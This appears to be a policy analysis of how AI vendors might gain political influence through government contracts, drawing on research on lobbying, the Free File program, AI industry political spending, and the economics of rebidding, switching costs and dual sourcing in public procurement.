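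The study uses elections from before Brazil banned corporate donations in 2015, so it doesn't measure the ban's effect, but a ban on donations doesn't affect a campaign's suppliers or party members. Some of the suppliers' gains may also be legitimate, because a mayor who used a reliable printer during the campaign has a reason to hire it again.

### How far this applies to AI vendors

None of these samples isolates AI vendors. The US contract data end in 2018 at the latest, before the government began buying AI assistants in large numbers. How well the findings apply to AI vendors depends on what the government buys and how it buys it.

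Military AI most closely resembles the cases where researchers have linked political influence to contracting. The Defense Department accounts for nearly all the potential value in the latest Brookings count of federal AI contracts. It is an executive department, the type of agency where Fazekas and colleagues found the strongest link between donations and risk. Its AI budget has also grown quickly, as its whole budget did after 2001. Firms with lobbyists gained more from that earlier growth than firms without them. But the Pentagon was then buying much more of familiar goods and services from an established industry, so the comparison is inexact.

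AI purchases also leave officials a lot of room for judgement. *Valuing Ideological Customer Capital* notes that US agencies may weigh criteria other than price even in a full and open competition. An official can favour a vendor more safely when quality is hard to measure, as it is for a system that summarises medical records. The official can also write the requirements around one product. Fazekas and colleagues warn that favouritism in technical fields such as IT can enter through these early choices and leave the tender looking regular, in which case their index would miss it.

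The index could also exaggerate the problem. In a young market, an agency may receive one bid because only one company has a working product with the necessary security clearance. The index would count that as a warning sign even if nobody had made a political donation.

Renegotiation is a greater danger in contracts for custom AI systems than in orders for standard products. A custom claims system needs changes every time the law changes, and each change gives a politically connected vendor a chance to seek better terms. There is little to renegotiate when an agency orders ChatGPT or Claude at GSA's published discount, and a former official on the vendor's board can't do much about the price of one order. The vendor would gain far more from influence over its negotiations with GSA.

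The Pentagon's prototype agreements with AI developers give officials more freedom than ordinary contracts do, so a vendor with political influence would have good reason to use it there. But Fazekas and colleagues did not study this kind of agreement, and existing studies can't show whether any vendor has used its influence this way.

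## Whether contracts bring political influence

Public spending transfers political power to a vendor only if winning a contract gives the vendor more say over laws, budgets or procurement rules. Donations and lobbying may help some companies win government work, but those companies had influence before the contract began. Political scientists have a theory of how public spending creates political influence, though most of their evidence comes from pensions, loans and health insurance.

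### How programmes create their own defenders

Policy feedback is the theory, set out in Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), that a government programme changes the politics around it. A programme gives some people money and a reason to organise in its defence. It also affects what people notice about government and whom they credit or blame for what it does.

Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) traced this process in US Social Security. As pensions grew, older Americans became more active in politics and mobilised when politicians threatened the programme. Poorer pensioners, who relied on their pensions most, were especially active on the issue.

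A vendor can have far more reason to defend a contract than any one taxpayer has to oppose it. Suppose a country with 100 million taxpayers could save $100 million a year by cancelling a contract. Each taxpayer would gain a dollar, which isn't worth a phone call. The vendor would lose $100 million, so it could sensibly spend a few million on lobbyists to prevent the cancellation, and profits from the contract can help pay them.

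A programme can be cut even if it has defenders. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Pierson found that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social spending much less than they wanted to, but Thatcher still sold off a great deal of public housing and reduced future state pensions. A programme can also create opponents. Medicare's AI reviews gave doctors and patients a reason to attack the pilot, as well as giving six vendors a reason to defend it.

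### Private companies inside public programmes

American student loans are a closer parallel to AI contracts, because the money went through companies. From 1965 the government paid banks subsidies for lending to students and guaranteed the loans, so the banks earned interest while taxpayers bore most of the risk. In 1993 Congress expanded a cheaper program in which the government lent to students directly. Lenders fought it for years by lobbying and by offering colleges better terms.

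In *The Submerged State* (2011), Suzanne Mettler argued that the design of the student loan programme favoured the lenders, who knew exactly what their government subsidy was worth. Students dealt with a bank and often didn't realise that the government was subsidising it, so few of them had an opinion about the subsidy.

Congress ended the guaranteed loans in 2010, after lenders had delayed a cheaper public alternative for 17 years. The financial crisis had left the lenders relying on emergency government help, and Democrats wanted the savings for other purposes. Some of the lenders then won contracts to collect payments on the government's own loans.

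Private insurers have been more successful in Medicare. Kimberly Morgan and Andrea Campbell describe in *The Delegated Welfare State* (2011) how Congress came to rely on private companies to deliver public benefits. Private plans now cover more than half of the people eligible for them. Many plans offer extras such as dental care, which patients could lose if payments to insurers were cut. Insurers can therefore ask their patients to call Congress when cuts are proposed.

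AI vendors may have a similar ally in public employees. An official who uses Claude or ChatGPT all day has a reason to defend the budget for it, and the health department's attempt to keep its Claude deployment suggests that such preferences have some influence. But employees may not care who makes their assistant, in which case they would defend spending on AI in general, which also helps the incumbent's rivals.

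### What contractors did when budgets fell

If contracts create political activity, lobbying should rise with government spending. In a summary of their research on the war in Afghanistan, Ağca and Igan report that the defence industry's lobbying rose from an average of about $60 million a year before 2001 to more than $120 million in 2022. US consumer prices rose by about 70% between 2000 and 2022, so if the lobbying figures aren't already adjusted for inflation, lobbying grew by only about a fifth in real terms, while military contracts grew much faster.

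A sudden budget cut is a better test than a long trend. In 2011 Congress passed a law that would cut spending automatically if a special committee failed to agree on savings. The committee failed, Congress delayed the cuts, and many contractors expected another delay, but the cuts took effect on 1 March 2013. A formula set the size of the cut to each budget account and exempted some accounts completely, so a company's losses depended on which accounts had been paying it.

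Ağca, Igan and colleagues (2025), in *Doing More for Less*, used this accident to study why contractors lobby. They first measured each firm's exposure, using its contracts from the two fiscal years before the cuts. In the simplest version, a firm that got $8 million of its $10 million in contracts from accounts that were later cut has an exposure of 80%. Other versions also reflect how deeply the government cut each account.

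They then compared lobbying in the last quarter of 2012 with lobbying in the second quarter of 2013, leaving out the quarter in which the cuts began. Their model has this form:

log(lobbying) = a + b × After + d × (After × Exposure) + controls + firm effect

"After" is 0 in the earlier quarter and 1 in the later one. b measures the change for a firm with no exposure, and d measures how much that change differs for a more exposed firm. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, such as one always having more lobbyists than another. The controls include size, research spending and industry concentration.

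The researchers also matched exposed firms with similar but less exposed ones, which left 138 listed companies that spent an average of $560,000 a quarter on lobbying. After the budget cuts, the least exposed 25% of firms reduced their lobbying spending by about 12%, while the most exposed 25% raised theirs by 1%. For a firm with average spending, a 12% reduction is $67,000 a quarter and a 1% increase is less than $6,000.

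The result therefore comes mostly from the firms that reduced their lobbying. It shows exposed firms defending their revenue only if they would have done the same had their contracts been safe. This is a reasonable assumption because the two groups' lobbying had followed similar trends beforehand. Both groups may have lobbied unusually hard in late 2012 to stop the cuts, but then the most exposed firms should have reduced their lobbying most afterwards, and they did not.

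Other results suggest that these firms wanted contracts for themselves. The gap was wider where competition was more intense and among firms that depended more on government. Exposed firms kept lobbying the agencies that award contracts, while the others divided their efforts more evenly between agencies and Congress. In most industries, companies' own lobbying also grew relative to that of their trade associations, which had led the campaign against the cuts as a whole. Firms that lobbied more later received more contracts.

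The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier version, Agca, Igan and colleagues (2019) estimated a fall of 3.1% for the least exposed firms and a rise of 3.3% for the most exposed, about half the gap in the later version. They also concluded more firmly that firms were at least partly seeking favours. They noted that firms that lobbied harder did not later outperform other exposed firms, though one might expect them to if they had been telling officials about their superior abilities. The 2025 version still leans towards favour-seeking as the explanation but gives more weight to the possibility that firms were passing on useful information.

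*Doing More for Less* is good evidence that companies with public revenue will spend money to protect it, but weak evidence that a new contract makes a company politically active, because nearly all the firms it studied were already lobbying. Only 337 of the 6,181 contractors in the initial sample, about 5%, could be matched to lobbying records. Some matches may have failed, but most contractors seem not to lobby at all. A company may also fight harder to avoid a loss than to build on a gain, and spending more on lobbyists doesn't guarantee that it will get what it wants.

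A direct test would compare companies that narrowly won their first large contract with companies that narrowly lost, and follow their lobbying for several years. Agencies often score bids, so the data exist, but they rarely publish the losers' scores. If the winners later lobbied more than the losers, and on matters beyond their own contracts, that would be much better evidence that public money creates political influence.

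### Intuit and the free tax return

Companies may also use political influence to stop the government from providing a service itself. In 2002, the George W. Bush administration wanted more people to file their tax returns online. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could have built a free website, which would have competed with Intuit's tax software, TurboTax. Instead, it signed the Free File agreement with Intuit and other software companies. The companies agreed to give free software to most taxpayers, and the IRS promised not to offer competing software.

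The companies received no money under the agreement, but it protected them from a competitor that could offer its service for free. Government auditors found that only about 2.4% of eligible taxpayers filed through the programme in 2019, while more than 14 million eligible people may have paid for software. If those people paid an average of $50 each (an invented figure), the companies earned $700 million a year from customers they had agreed to serve for free.

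ProPublica reported in 2019 that Intuit had kept its Free File page out of Google's search results while advertising other "free" products that led many people to pay. That December, the IRS revised its agreement with the companies to ban them from hiding their free pages, and dropped its own promise not to compete with them. H&R Block, the other big tax-preparation company, left Free File in 2020. Intuit left in 2021, saying that the programme's rules limited what it could offer.

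Congress gave the IRS $15 million in 2022 to study a free filing service. The agency tested one, called Direct File, in 12 states in 2024, and 140,803 people filed returns with it. About 90% of the users who answered a survey rated it excellent or above average. In 2025 Direct File was open to taxpayers in 25 states, and almost 300,000 filed through it. That November the IRS told states that it would not offer the service in 2026.

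Intuit had opposed Direct File throughout, calling it "a solution in search of a problem". The company argued that people with simple returns could already file for free and that an agency that collects taxes and audits returns shouldn't also prepare them. The second argument has some merit, since the IRS has little reason to look for deductions a taxpayer has missed. But Intuit also has a conflict of interest, because it makes money by selling upgrades, and Direct File was optional.

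Opponents also objected to the cost. The IRS put the total for the 2024 pilot at $24.6 million, or about $175 per return, which is more than many people pay for commercial software. Only $2.4 million of that, or about $17 per return, went on running the service. The rest paid for studying, designing and building it, and that cost per return would have fallen as more people used the service. The government closed Direct File when it was handling only about 0.2% of individual returns.

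The companies lobbied for this outcome, but other causes may have been enough. Many Republicans distrust the IRS and had objected to Direct File from the start, and before Donald Trump took office, a group of House Republicans asked him to end it. His administration then cut IRS staff and closed 18F, the technology team that had helped build the service. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that few people had used it and that private companies could do better. A conservative administration might have reached that view without Intuit's lobbying.

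The companies kept the government out of online filing for about two decades but then failed to prevent the pilot under a president who supported it. This suggests that their influence depended a good deal on who held office.

Intuit's motive was to keep the people who paid for TurboTax, not to protect public contracts. An AI vendor with hardly any government revenue could have the same reason to oppose a government-built assistant for the public. The risk seems smaller for tools that only officials use, because a vendor loses less when an agency builds its own. The availability of better commercial products was enough to explain why the British government stopped developing Redbox, its assistant for civil servants.

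The promise not to compete in the Free File agreement lasted 17 years, which illustrates a risk for any government that buys AI. Such a promise costs nothing in the year officials sign it, so it may look like a good bargain, but it can remain in force after everyone who negotiated it has left.

### What AI companies spend on politics

AI developers' spending on federal lobbying has grown quickly from a low base. In 2024, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. In 2025, each spent about $3 million, or roughly $750,000 a quarter. Without adjusting for inflation, that is not far above the quarterly average of $560,000 for firms in *Doing More for Less* in 2012 and 2013, so by this measure the two developers look like ordinary large contractors.

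AI companies look much less ordinary in elections. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on a race if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Sledge (2026) analysed spending by the AI industry's super PACs in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, written for The Intercept. The largest network, Leading the Future, received much of its money from an OpenAI executive and from investors in OpenAI. Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit arm of its main rival, Public First, in February 2026.

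The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. They spent $21.3 million of this on one candidate, Alex Bores, whom one network opposed and the other supported. Bores, a New York state legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI, was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost in June and later said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

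Leading the Future was more cautious after the primaries. It had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and held $34 million in cash at its last report. Only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The network also passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

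These committees mostly sought to influence regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes an effort to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. Public First wanted candidates who favour stronger safeguards. A company that sold only to private customers would have just as much reason to care about either aim. But state rules sometimes cover AI in public services, so a vendor that blocked them could also gain more freedom in how it runs those services.

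The AI super PACs' spending didn't reliably win elections. Most of the Republicans they backed lost in November, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest general-election bet, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, which opposed the industry's campaign against regulation, called the results "a crushing blow" to that campaign, but candidates lose for many reasons. A super PAC can also influence politicians without winning many races, because a state legislator who saw what Bores went through may decide not to write an AI bill.

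The split between the two networks limits what either can achieve. Defence contractors can all agree on a larger defence budget, and AI vendors would presumably agree on a larger budget for AI services. But on regulation, money connected with OpenAI and money from Anthropic partly offset each other, so a government that buys from both companies isn't facing a united industry.

### How much of the money comes from governments

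Public contracts can have paid for little of this. Companies' dependence on government revenue varies enormously:

| Company | Period | Government revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | 2025 | $2.4 billion | 53.7% |
| Palantir | Third quarter of 2026 | About $1.15 billion | 49.5% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Less than $46 million, if the share below applies | Under 1% |
| Anthropic | January to September 2026 | Less than $332 million, if the share below applies | Under 1% |
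| OpenAI | 2025 | Not published | Probably a few per cent at most |

Anthropic said in the prospectus for its 2026 share offering that government agencies account for less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026). The dollar limits in the table apply that share to revenue figures from *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, which gives $4.6 billion for 2025 and $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The share may have been different in each period.

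The share of OpenAI's revenue that comes from government has to be estimated. If each of its roughly one million government users had brought in $191 a year, the old list price for federal agencies, the total would have been $191 million, or about 1.5% of the roughly $13 billion that OpenAI earned in 2025. From August of that year, it charged each federal agency only $1. Its agreement with the Pentagon was capped at $200 million, only part of which it could have earned in a single year.

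Anthropic's and OpenAI's political spending would have changed very little if every government had stopped buying from them. Most of Leading the Future's money came from individuals and investors, whose wealth depends on what private customers and shareholders will pay, not on government contracts.

Even so, a small share of a huge company's revenue can be a lot of money in politics. If governments paid Anthropic $300 million over nine months, a tenth of that would more than cover its $20 million gift to Public First. A company has a stronger motive to defend its contracts when they make up a larger share of its revenue, but how much lobbying they could pay for depends on their dollar value. Anthropic could pay for its lobbying from government revenue, though it has enough other revenue that it doesn't need to.

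Palantir has both the motive and the means to seek political influence. Its revenue from governments in the third quarter of 2026 was about 80% higher than a year earlier, judging by the figures in 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of its earnings call. The account gives total revenue of $2.313 billion, up 96%, and commercial revenue of $1.168 billion, up 113%. Palantir's commercial sales in the United States also passed its sales to the US government for the first time that quarter, as Dina (2026) reports in *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*, which could suggest that the company is becoming less dependent on public money even as its government revenue grows.

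Governments' share of Palantir's revenue fell slightly while the amount they paid grew rapidly. At the third-quarter rate, Palantir would earn about $4.6 billion a year from governments. A thousandth of that would be more than either OpenAI or Anthropic spent on lobbying in 2025. *Doing More for Less* implies that a company in this position would lobby hard to protect its contracts if budgets fell. But Palantir's contracts have been growing, and the study offers little guidance on what companies do then.

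Company accounts also leave out their owners' wealth. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, told investors that good relations with US agencies are critical to its business, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). NASA and the Pentagon were essential early customers for its rockets. SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections and then led the new administration's campaign to cut government spending.

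This is probably the clearest case of public contracts helping to build a fortune that was then used in politics. The contracts were for launches and satellites, though, rather than AI. A large part of Musk's wealth also came from the carmaker Tesla, so he could have spent the same amount without SpaceX.

### Access, credibility and indispensability

Even a small contract can bring political influence. A vendor that runs a service meets the officials in charge every week, learns their plans early and can suggest what they should ask for next. Companies hire people who are good at this. Anthropic's new head of global public sector is Teresa Carlson, who previously built Amazon's government cloud business. At a cybersecurity conference in September 2026, she called for an open dialogue with government, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

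In June 2025, the US Army made senior technology executives, including Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, and OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, part-time officers so that they could advise it. The Army has good reason to want their advice, since it lacks their expertise, and it said it would guard against conflicts of interest. But an executive who is kept away from his own company's contracts still influences how the Army thinks about software, and that influence could be worth more to the company than any single contract.

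Access may matter most for procurement rules, because few people outside the industry pay attention to them. In October 2024 Sankar published an essay, *The Defense Reformation*, that attacked the Pentagon's buying as slow and centralised. The following April, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and to make more use of other transactions, the flexible agreements for prototypes, and both changes suit Palantir.

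The timing doesn't show that Sankar caused the order. Congress had told agencies to prefer commercial products as early as 1994, and many officials, start-ups and independent experts wanted faster buying too. How much Palantir's contracts contributed is also unclear. They gave Sankar experience that made his criticism worth reading, but a company that had failed to win any contracts might have made the same complaints more loudly, as Palantir did when it sued the Army in 2016.

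Government work also gives AI companies credibility with private customers. A bank that is nervous about AI may trust a model that intelligence agencies have approved, so a small government contract can lead to larger private ones. A dispute with the government can have the opposite effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's prospectus warned its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, avoid its products or demand extra protection in their contracts. Governments provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, but their opinion of the company affects much of its other revenue.

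Dependence on public contracts gives the government at least as much power over the vendor as it gives the vendor over the government. A company that relies on an agency's good opinion will hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and its private revenue made that easier. Palantir would find it far harder to refuse a customer of that size. Dependence can therefore make a vendor more obedient as well as more eager to lobby.

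A vendor gains leverage when the government can't do without its product. After Musk and Trump fell out in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts. Officials reviewed SpaceX's work and concluded that most of it was too important to give up, according to the Wall Street Journal. No other company could launch as many satellites or carry astronauts as reliably.

AI vendors have not reached that position with the models they sell. In October the military was still struggling to remove Claude, but Anthropic had little leverage because the military could keep running its existing copies and had signed deals with Anthropic's competitors.

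Anthropic regained the White House's attention in April with Mythos, its cybersecurity model. That influence came from a model that nobody else could match, and private customers and investors had paid for most of its development. It gave Anthropic little protection, because a government order in June made the company disable two of its models. The government later lifted the restrictions, but Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company thinks they could return.

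A platform such as Palantir's Maven is more likely to make its vendor indispensable, because leaving it gets harder with each year of use. The company can use that dependence in budget negotiations without hiring lobbyists, since Congress would find it difficult to cut money for a system that commanders use every day. This is the most plausible way for AI contracts to produce political power, but it depends on lock-in and weakens once another company can take over the work.

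## Competitive rebidding

Rebidding gives another company a chance to take over the work when a contract ends. In 1859 the English reformer Edwin Chadwick suggested that companies should compete for the right to supply all of London with water, each naming a weekly price per house. He called this "competition for the field", as quoted in Crocker and Masten (1996), *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*. The companies compete before the service begins, and only the winner runs it.

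### Demsetz's case and Williamson's reply

Harold Demsetz revived the idea in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968). A town needs only one network of water pipes, and economists had concluded that its owner would charge a monopoly price unless the government regulated it. Demsetz pointed out that companies can compete to become the only supplier. If ten companies bid and the town chooses the one that promises households the lowest price, competition pushes that price down towards cost. Richard Posner went further in 1972 and urged cities to auction cable television franchises (the right to run the service for a set term) in this way.

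Demsetz had set aside long-lived equipment and uncertainty about the future as "irrelevant complications". Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, replied that these complications decide whether the scheme works. The government and the winning bidder will have to renegotiate a long contract when the other bidders are no longer competing. Short contracts avoid this problem, but only if rivals can bid on equal terms each time, a condition called bidding parity.

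Williamson doubted that rivals could compete with the incumbent on equal terms when a contract is rebid. The incumbent's employees have experience that a rival lacks, and they may not want to move to a new employer. A rival could buy the incumbent's equipment, but the two companies would argue over its value. An incumbent that expected to lose would also have little reason to maintain the equipment.

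His main example was Oakland, California, which invited bids for a cable television system in 1970. The city promised a 15-year contract to the company with the lowest monthly fee for basic service and left the price of the second tier of channels to be agreed later. The contract provided for damages, and the city could end it if the company fell behind schedule. As Crocker and Masten recount, the simple rule for choosing a winner encouraged misleading bids, and disputes over price, quality and timing followed. The city was unable or unwilling to take over the system and give it to another operator, so it could only regulate the company or put up with it.

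GSA's first AI deals had a similar gap, since they set a very low entry price but no renewal price. However, Oakland had one cable network, whereas GSA had three companies whose products already worked.

### How often cable companies lost their franchises

Williamson accepted that one city might not be typical. Zupan (1989), in *Cable Franchise Renewals*, looked for the same problem across the United States. Of 3,516 communities with cable, only seven, about one in 500, had not renewed with the incumbent. Taken alone, that number suggests rivals had almost no chance.

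However, incumbents don't seem to have exploited their position much. Zupan compared 59 renewals with 66 new franchises from the same period. If incumbents were exploiting cities, the renewals should have had worse terms, but the two groups differed significantly on only two of six terms, channel capacity and the price of the leading pay tier. Zupan thought companies held back because of their reputations, penalty clauses, the cities' own bargaining power and the risk that a city would run the system itself.

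This is reassuring, but the comparison may understate how much the incumbents benefited. A company with a new franchise still had to lay its cables, while an incumbent had already laid most of them and perhaps recovered the cost. Similar terms could therefore have left the incumbent with a larger profit.

A companion article, *The Efficacy of Franchise Bidding Schemes in the Case of Cable Television* (Zupan 1989), used a survey of 66 cable systems and found lower rates where more companies had competed for the franchise, and higher rates where local governments had asked for extras, such as free connections for public buildings. Competition had given the cities bargaining power, and officials used part of it to get these extras for themselves.

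Prager (1990), in *Firm Behavior in Franchise Monopoly Markets*, asked representatives of 221 communities about their cable companies. She found some opportunism but didn't consider it severe, although more than a fifth of the communities reported problems such as major disputes, delays or mediocre service. Crocker and Masten object that nobody can judge these numbers without knowing how well regulation would have done in the same places.

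Communities in Prager's survey were happier with companies that ran more than 20 systems, probably because those companies had more reputation to lose. The large AI vendors also sell to many agencies, but a bad reputation spreads only if customers tell each other about their experiences.

Like cable franchises, French water franchises rarely change hands, even though towns auction them periodically, according to *Revenue Based Auctions and Unbundling Infrastructure Franchises*. An incumbent may keep winning because nobody else can compete, or because the threat of competition makes it offer good terms.

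### Whether to count the switching cost

Federal offices buying mainframes wanted evaluators to add the cost of switching vendors to bids from the incumbent's rivals. In *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, Cabral and Greenstein (1990) showed that ignoring this cost can save the government money, because the incumbent then has to bid lower.

Suppose, as in the two-period model, that the switching cost is 4 and both vendors' costs are 10. An agency that counts the switching cost pays the incumbent 14. If the agency ignores the switching cost, the incumbent must bid 10 to keep the contract, and the agency avoids switching provided that the incumbent wins ties.

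Now suppose the rival's cost is 9. An agency that counts the switching cost treats the rival's best offer as 13, and the incumbent wins at that price. If the agency ignores the switching cost, the rival wins by bidding just under 10, which the incumbent can't match. The agency then pays 10 for the service and 4 for the move, or 14 in total.

| Rival's cost | Agency counts the switching cost | Agency ignores the switching cost |
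|---|---|---|
| 12 | Incumbent wins, total 16 | Incumbent wins, total 12 |
| 10 | Incumbent wins, total 14 | Incumbent wins, total 10 |
| 9 | Incumbent wins, total 13 | Rival wins, total 14 |
| 5 | Rival wins, total 10 | Rival wins, total 14 |

An agency saves money by ignoring the switching cost when it compares bids if the incumbent is at least as efficient as its rivals, because a rival's bid then pushes the price down without causing the agency to switch vendors. When a rival is cheaper, the agency does better to include the switching cost.

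A government with many offices can apply the same reasoning across all of them. Suppose one vendor's cost is 9 and the other's is 10, and a share m of the offices now use the more expensive vendor. If the government ignores switching costs, those offices pay 14 each and the rest pay 10, for an average of 10 + 4m. If it counts switching costs, those offices pay 13 and the rest pay 14, for an average of 14 − m. The averages are equal when m is 0.8, so ignoring switching costs is cheaper when fewer than 80% of offices use the more expensive vendor. If half do, the average is 12 when the government ignores switching costs and 13.5 when it counts them.

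An agency can also count only part of the switching cost. In the case where the rival's cost is 9, adding slightly more than 1 to the rival's bid would let the incumbent win at slightly more than 10, which is lower than both 13 and 14. In one of Cabral and Greenstein's simulations, the best policy was to count about a fifth of the switching cost. But an agency would have to know a lot about vendors' costs to choose the right fraction, and the model assumes that the vendors' products are equally good.

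### Why the promise has to be credible

Ignoring the switching cost works only if the incumbent believes the agency will do it. Suppose the rival bids just under 10 and the incumbent bids 10. Keeping the incumbent would cost 10 and switching would cost 14, so officials would want to change the rules and stay. If they are free to do so, the incumbent can predict this and won't bid 10.

In the 1970s, US federal agencies could keep this promise because the General Services Administration chose the winner of most large computer purchases and had to follow administrative law. The office that would suffer from switching vendors couldn't change the result. Cabral and Greenstein would expect offices to complain about unnecessary switching even under a good policy, because an office may have to pay for its move while the savings from lower bids go to others.

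A 1980 GAO report supported the offices. The auditors studied six purchases and concluded that counting conversion costs would have changed the winner in two of them. But they assumed that vendors would have bid the same prices under either rule, which Cabral and Greenstein dispute.

No one plays GSA's old role for AI assistants, because each agency decides what to order and its staff would have to change their habits if it switched. The health department's notice about Claude went to the opposite extreme by making continuity the requirement. A promise to ignore switching costs would also be harder to defend for a benefits system than for an office mainframe, because some of the burden would fall on people waiting for a decision.

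A repeat buyer may be able to use switching costs to its advantage. *Managing Switching Costs in Multiperiod Procurements with Strategic Buyers* (Lewis and Yildirim, 2005) describes a buyer with two possible vendors whose costs change from year to year. Suppose each vendor's cost is equally likely to be 8 or 12 in any year, and only that vendor knows which. With no switching cost, the buyer does best by holding an auction each year, and pays 11 on average.

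Adding a switching cost of 1 makes a lost contract harder to win back, so the incumbent will accept less money to keep it. If everyone values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, the incumbent will work for 10.2 even in a year when its cost is 12. The buyer's average yearly cost falls to about 9.5, including the cost of occasional switches.

The buyer in this model offers each vendor a take-it-or-leave-it price and replaces the incumbent whenever the rival reports a lower cost. Few public agencies have that much freedom or are that willing to switch. The advantage over an ordinary auction also shrinks as the number of vendors grows, because the auction then leaves vendors little profit. But the model shows why a record of switching vendors is valuable, since an incumbent has no reason to accept a lower price from an agency that has never switched.

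### More bidders can mean worse work

The examples so far treat the winning price as the whole cost of a contract. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) examines how work on US defence contracts went after the award. Agencies had to publicise contracts they expected to exceed $25,000 on a central website. The paper compares awards on either side of that threshold, from $10,000 to $40,000.

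Publicizing contracts raised the number of bids by about 60% and lowered prices by 6%, but it also made cost overruns 7% more likely and delays 8% more likely. These problems arose mainly in services and in complex contracts, while competition saved money on simple goods.

The reason seems to be that different companies won. Without publicity, officials could invite vendors they knew, and those vendors were less prone to overruns. The companies attracted by publicity had slightly lower costs but performed worse after the award. Carril and colleagues found little evidence that a given company did worse work when it faced more competition.

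They estimate that publicising nearly all purchases of simple products, but few of the complex ones, would cut average costs by 1.5%, or $104 million a year. In their model, letting each office choose whether to publicise a purchase helped only when the purchase was moderately complex. Officials can use this freedom to avoid bad vendors or to favour the incumbent, and the estimates suggest that buyers like incumbents for reasons unrelated to cost.

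These were small contracts that went to the lowest bidder, so the percentages may not apply to a $50 million AI system, but the distinction between simple and complex purchases probably does. Buying a thousand accounts for a standard assistant is more like buying office supplies, and an agency can open that contract to everyone. A system that reads medical records and recommends disability decisions is a complex service, and inviting more bidders without checking their work first could produce a low price and a bad system.

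Past performance is therefore useful information, and an agency loses some of it if it has to treat every bidder as if they had never worked together. Beuve and Saussier (2021), in *Renegotiations and Renewals of Public Contracts*, studied French car parks and found that a moderate amount of renegotiation made renewal with the same company more likely, but only where the public authority had discretion over the award. They suggest that frequent renegotiation can show that the two sides have learned to adapt. But Brogaard and colleagues found that politically connected firms also renegotiate a lot, at the taxpayer's expense, so discretion can reward political connections as well as good performance.

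### How long a contract should last

Vendors want long contracts when they have to build something that only one customer can use. Crocker and Masten describe Paul Joskow's study of 277 contracts between coal mines and power companies, which found that contracts lasted longer when the two sides had made more specialised investments. American cities in the nineteenth century gave utilities such as gas and water companies franchises of 20 to 30 years, and sometimes 50, so that they would build the networks. These contracts went out of date, and writing more detailed ones didn't solve the problem. Cities eventually kept the contracts but left prices and performance to council committees or arbitrators, which was close to regulation.

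AI vendors build their models for customers worldwide, so no single agency has to promise 20 years of business to get one. The specialised work is connecting the model to the agency's records. Suppose that costs $6 million. A vendor has to recover $3 million a year under a two-year contract, but only $1 million a year under a six-year contract. The agency could instead pay the $6 million itself and own the connections. It could then offer a two-year contract without raising the price, and the next vendor might be able to reuse some of the work.

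### Keeping a second supplier

An agency can also keep two vendors at work throughout the contract, as the Pentagon sometimes does with weapons. Dominy, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems*, explain that companies usually compete once, to develop a weapon, and the winner may then produce it for 20 years without a rival. Under dual sourcing, two companies are able to make the weapon, and they bid each year for shares of the order, with the larger share going to the cheaper one.

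A buyer can sometimes put pressure on a vendor without having a full duplicate of its product. When the military had problems with the C-17 transport aircraft, it could threaten to buy an existing aircraft instead. A privately developed radio put similar pressure on the Joint Tactical Radio System. Both programmes could lose future orders, so their contractors had a reason to improve.

Dominy and colleagues also argue that profits from later production encourage a contractor to do the development work well, as long as those profits aren't guaranteed. Rebidding that removed every later profit would weaken this incentive. Dominy and colleagues found virtually no direct evidence that competition lowers the cost of developing a weapon, partly because the Pentagon awards so few development contracts without competition that there is little to compare.

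Dual sourcing should be cheaper for AI than for weapons, because the second vendor already has a working model and doesn't need a factory. An agency could send 70% of its routine drafting to one assistant and 30% to another, then adjust the shares every quarter. The agency would still have to connect, secure and test both assistants. An applicant's benefits decision shouldn't depend on which vendor got the file, so for those decisions the second system might be more useful as a check on the first, with a human resolving disagreements.

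### Fitting rebidding to AI services

Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, including up to a year for approval. AI developers release new models every few months, so a vendor could retire the model an agency chose before the contract begins.

One answer is for an agency to hold a full competition every few years to admit several vendors to an umbrella contract, then have those vendors compete for each order, which could take only weeks. Federal rules already direct officials to prefer several vendors for such contracts where practicable, and the health department's planned agreement would take this form. The agency should also reopen the umbrella contract from time to time, or the companies in it will be protected from newer ones.

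Splitting the service into layers serves the same purpose. The agency might buy the model from one company, the platform from another and the testing from a third, each under its own contract. It could then replace the model every year while keeping the platform for five. But when something fails, each company may blame the others. The Air Force used separate companies for the software and the integration of its logistics system, and the system still failed. The agency needs someone on staff who understands how the layers fit together.

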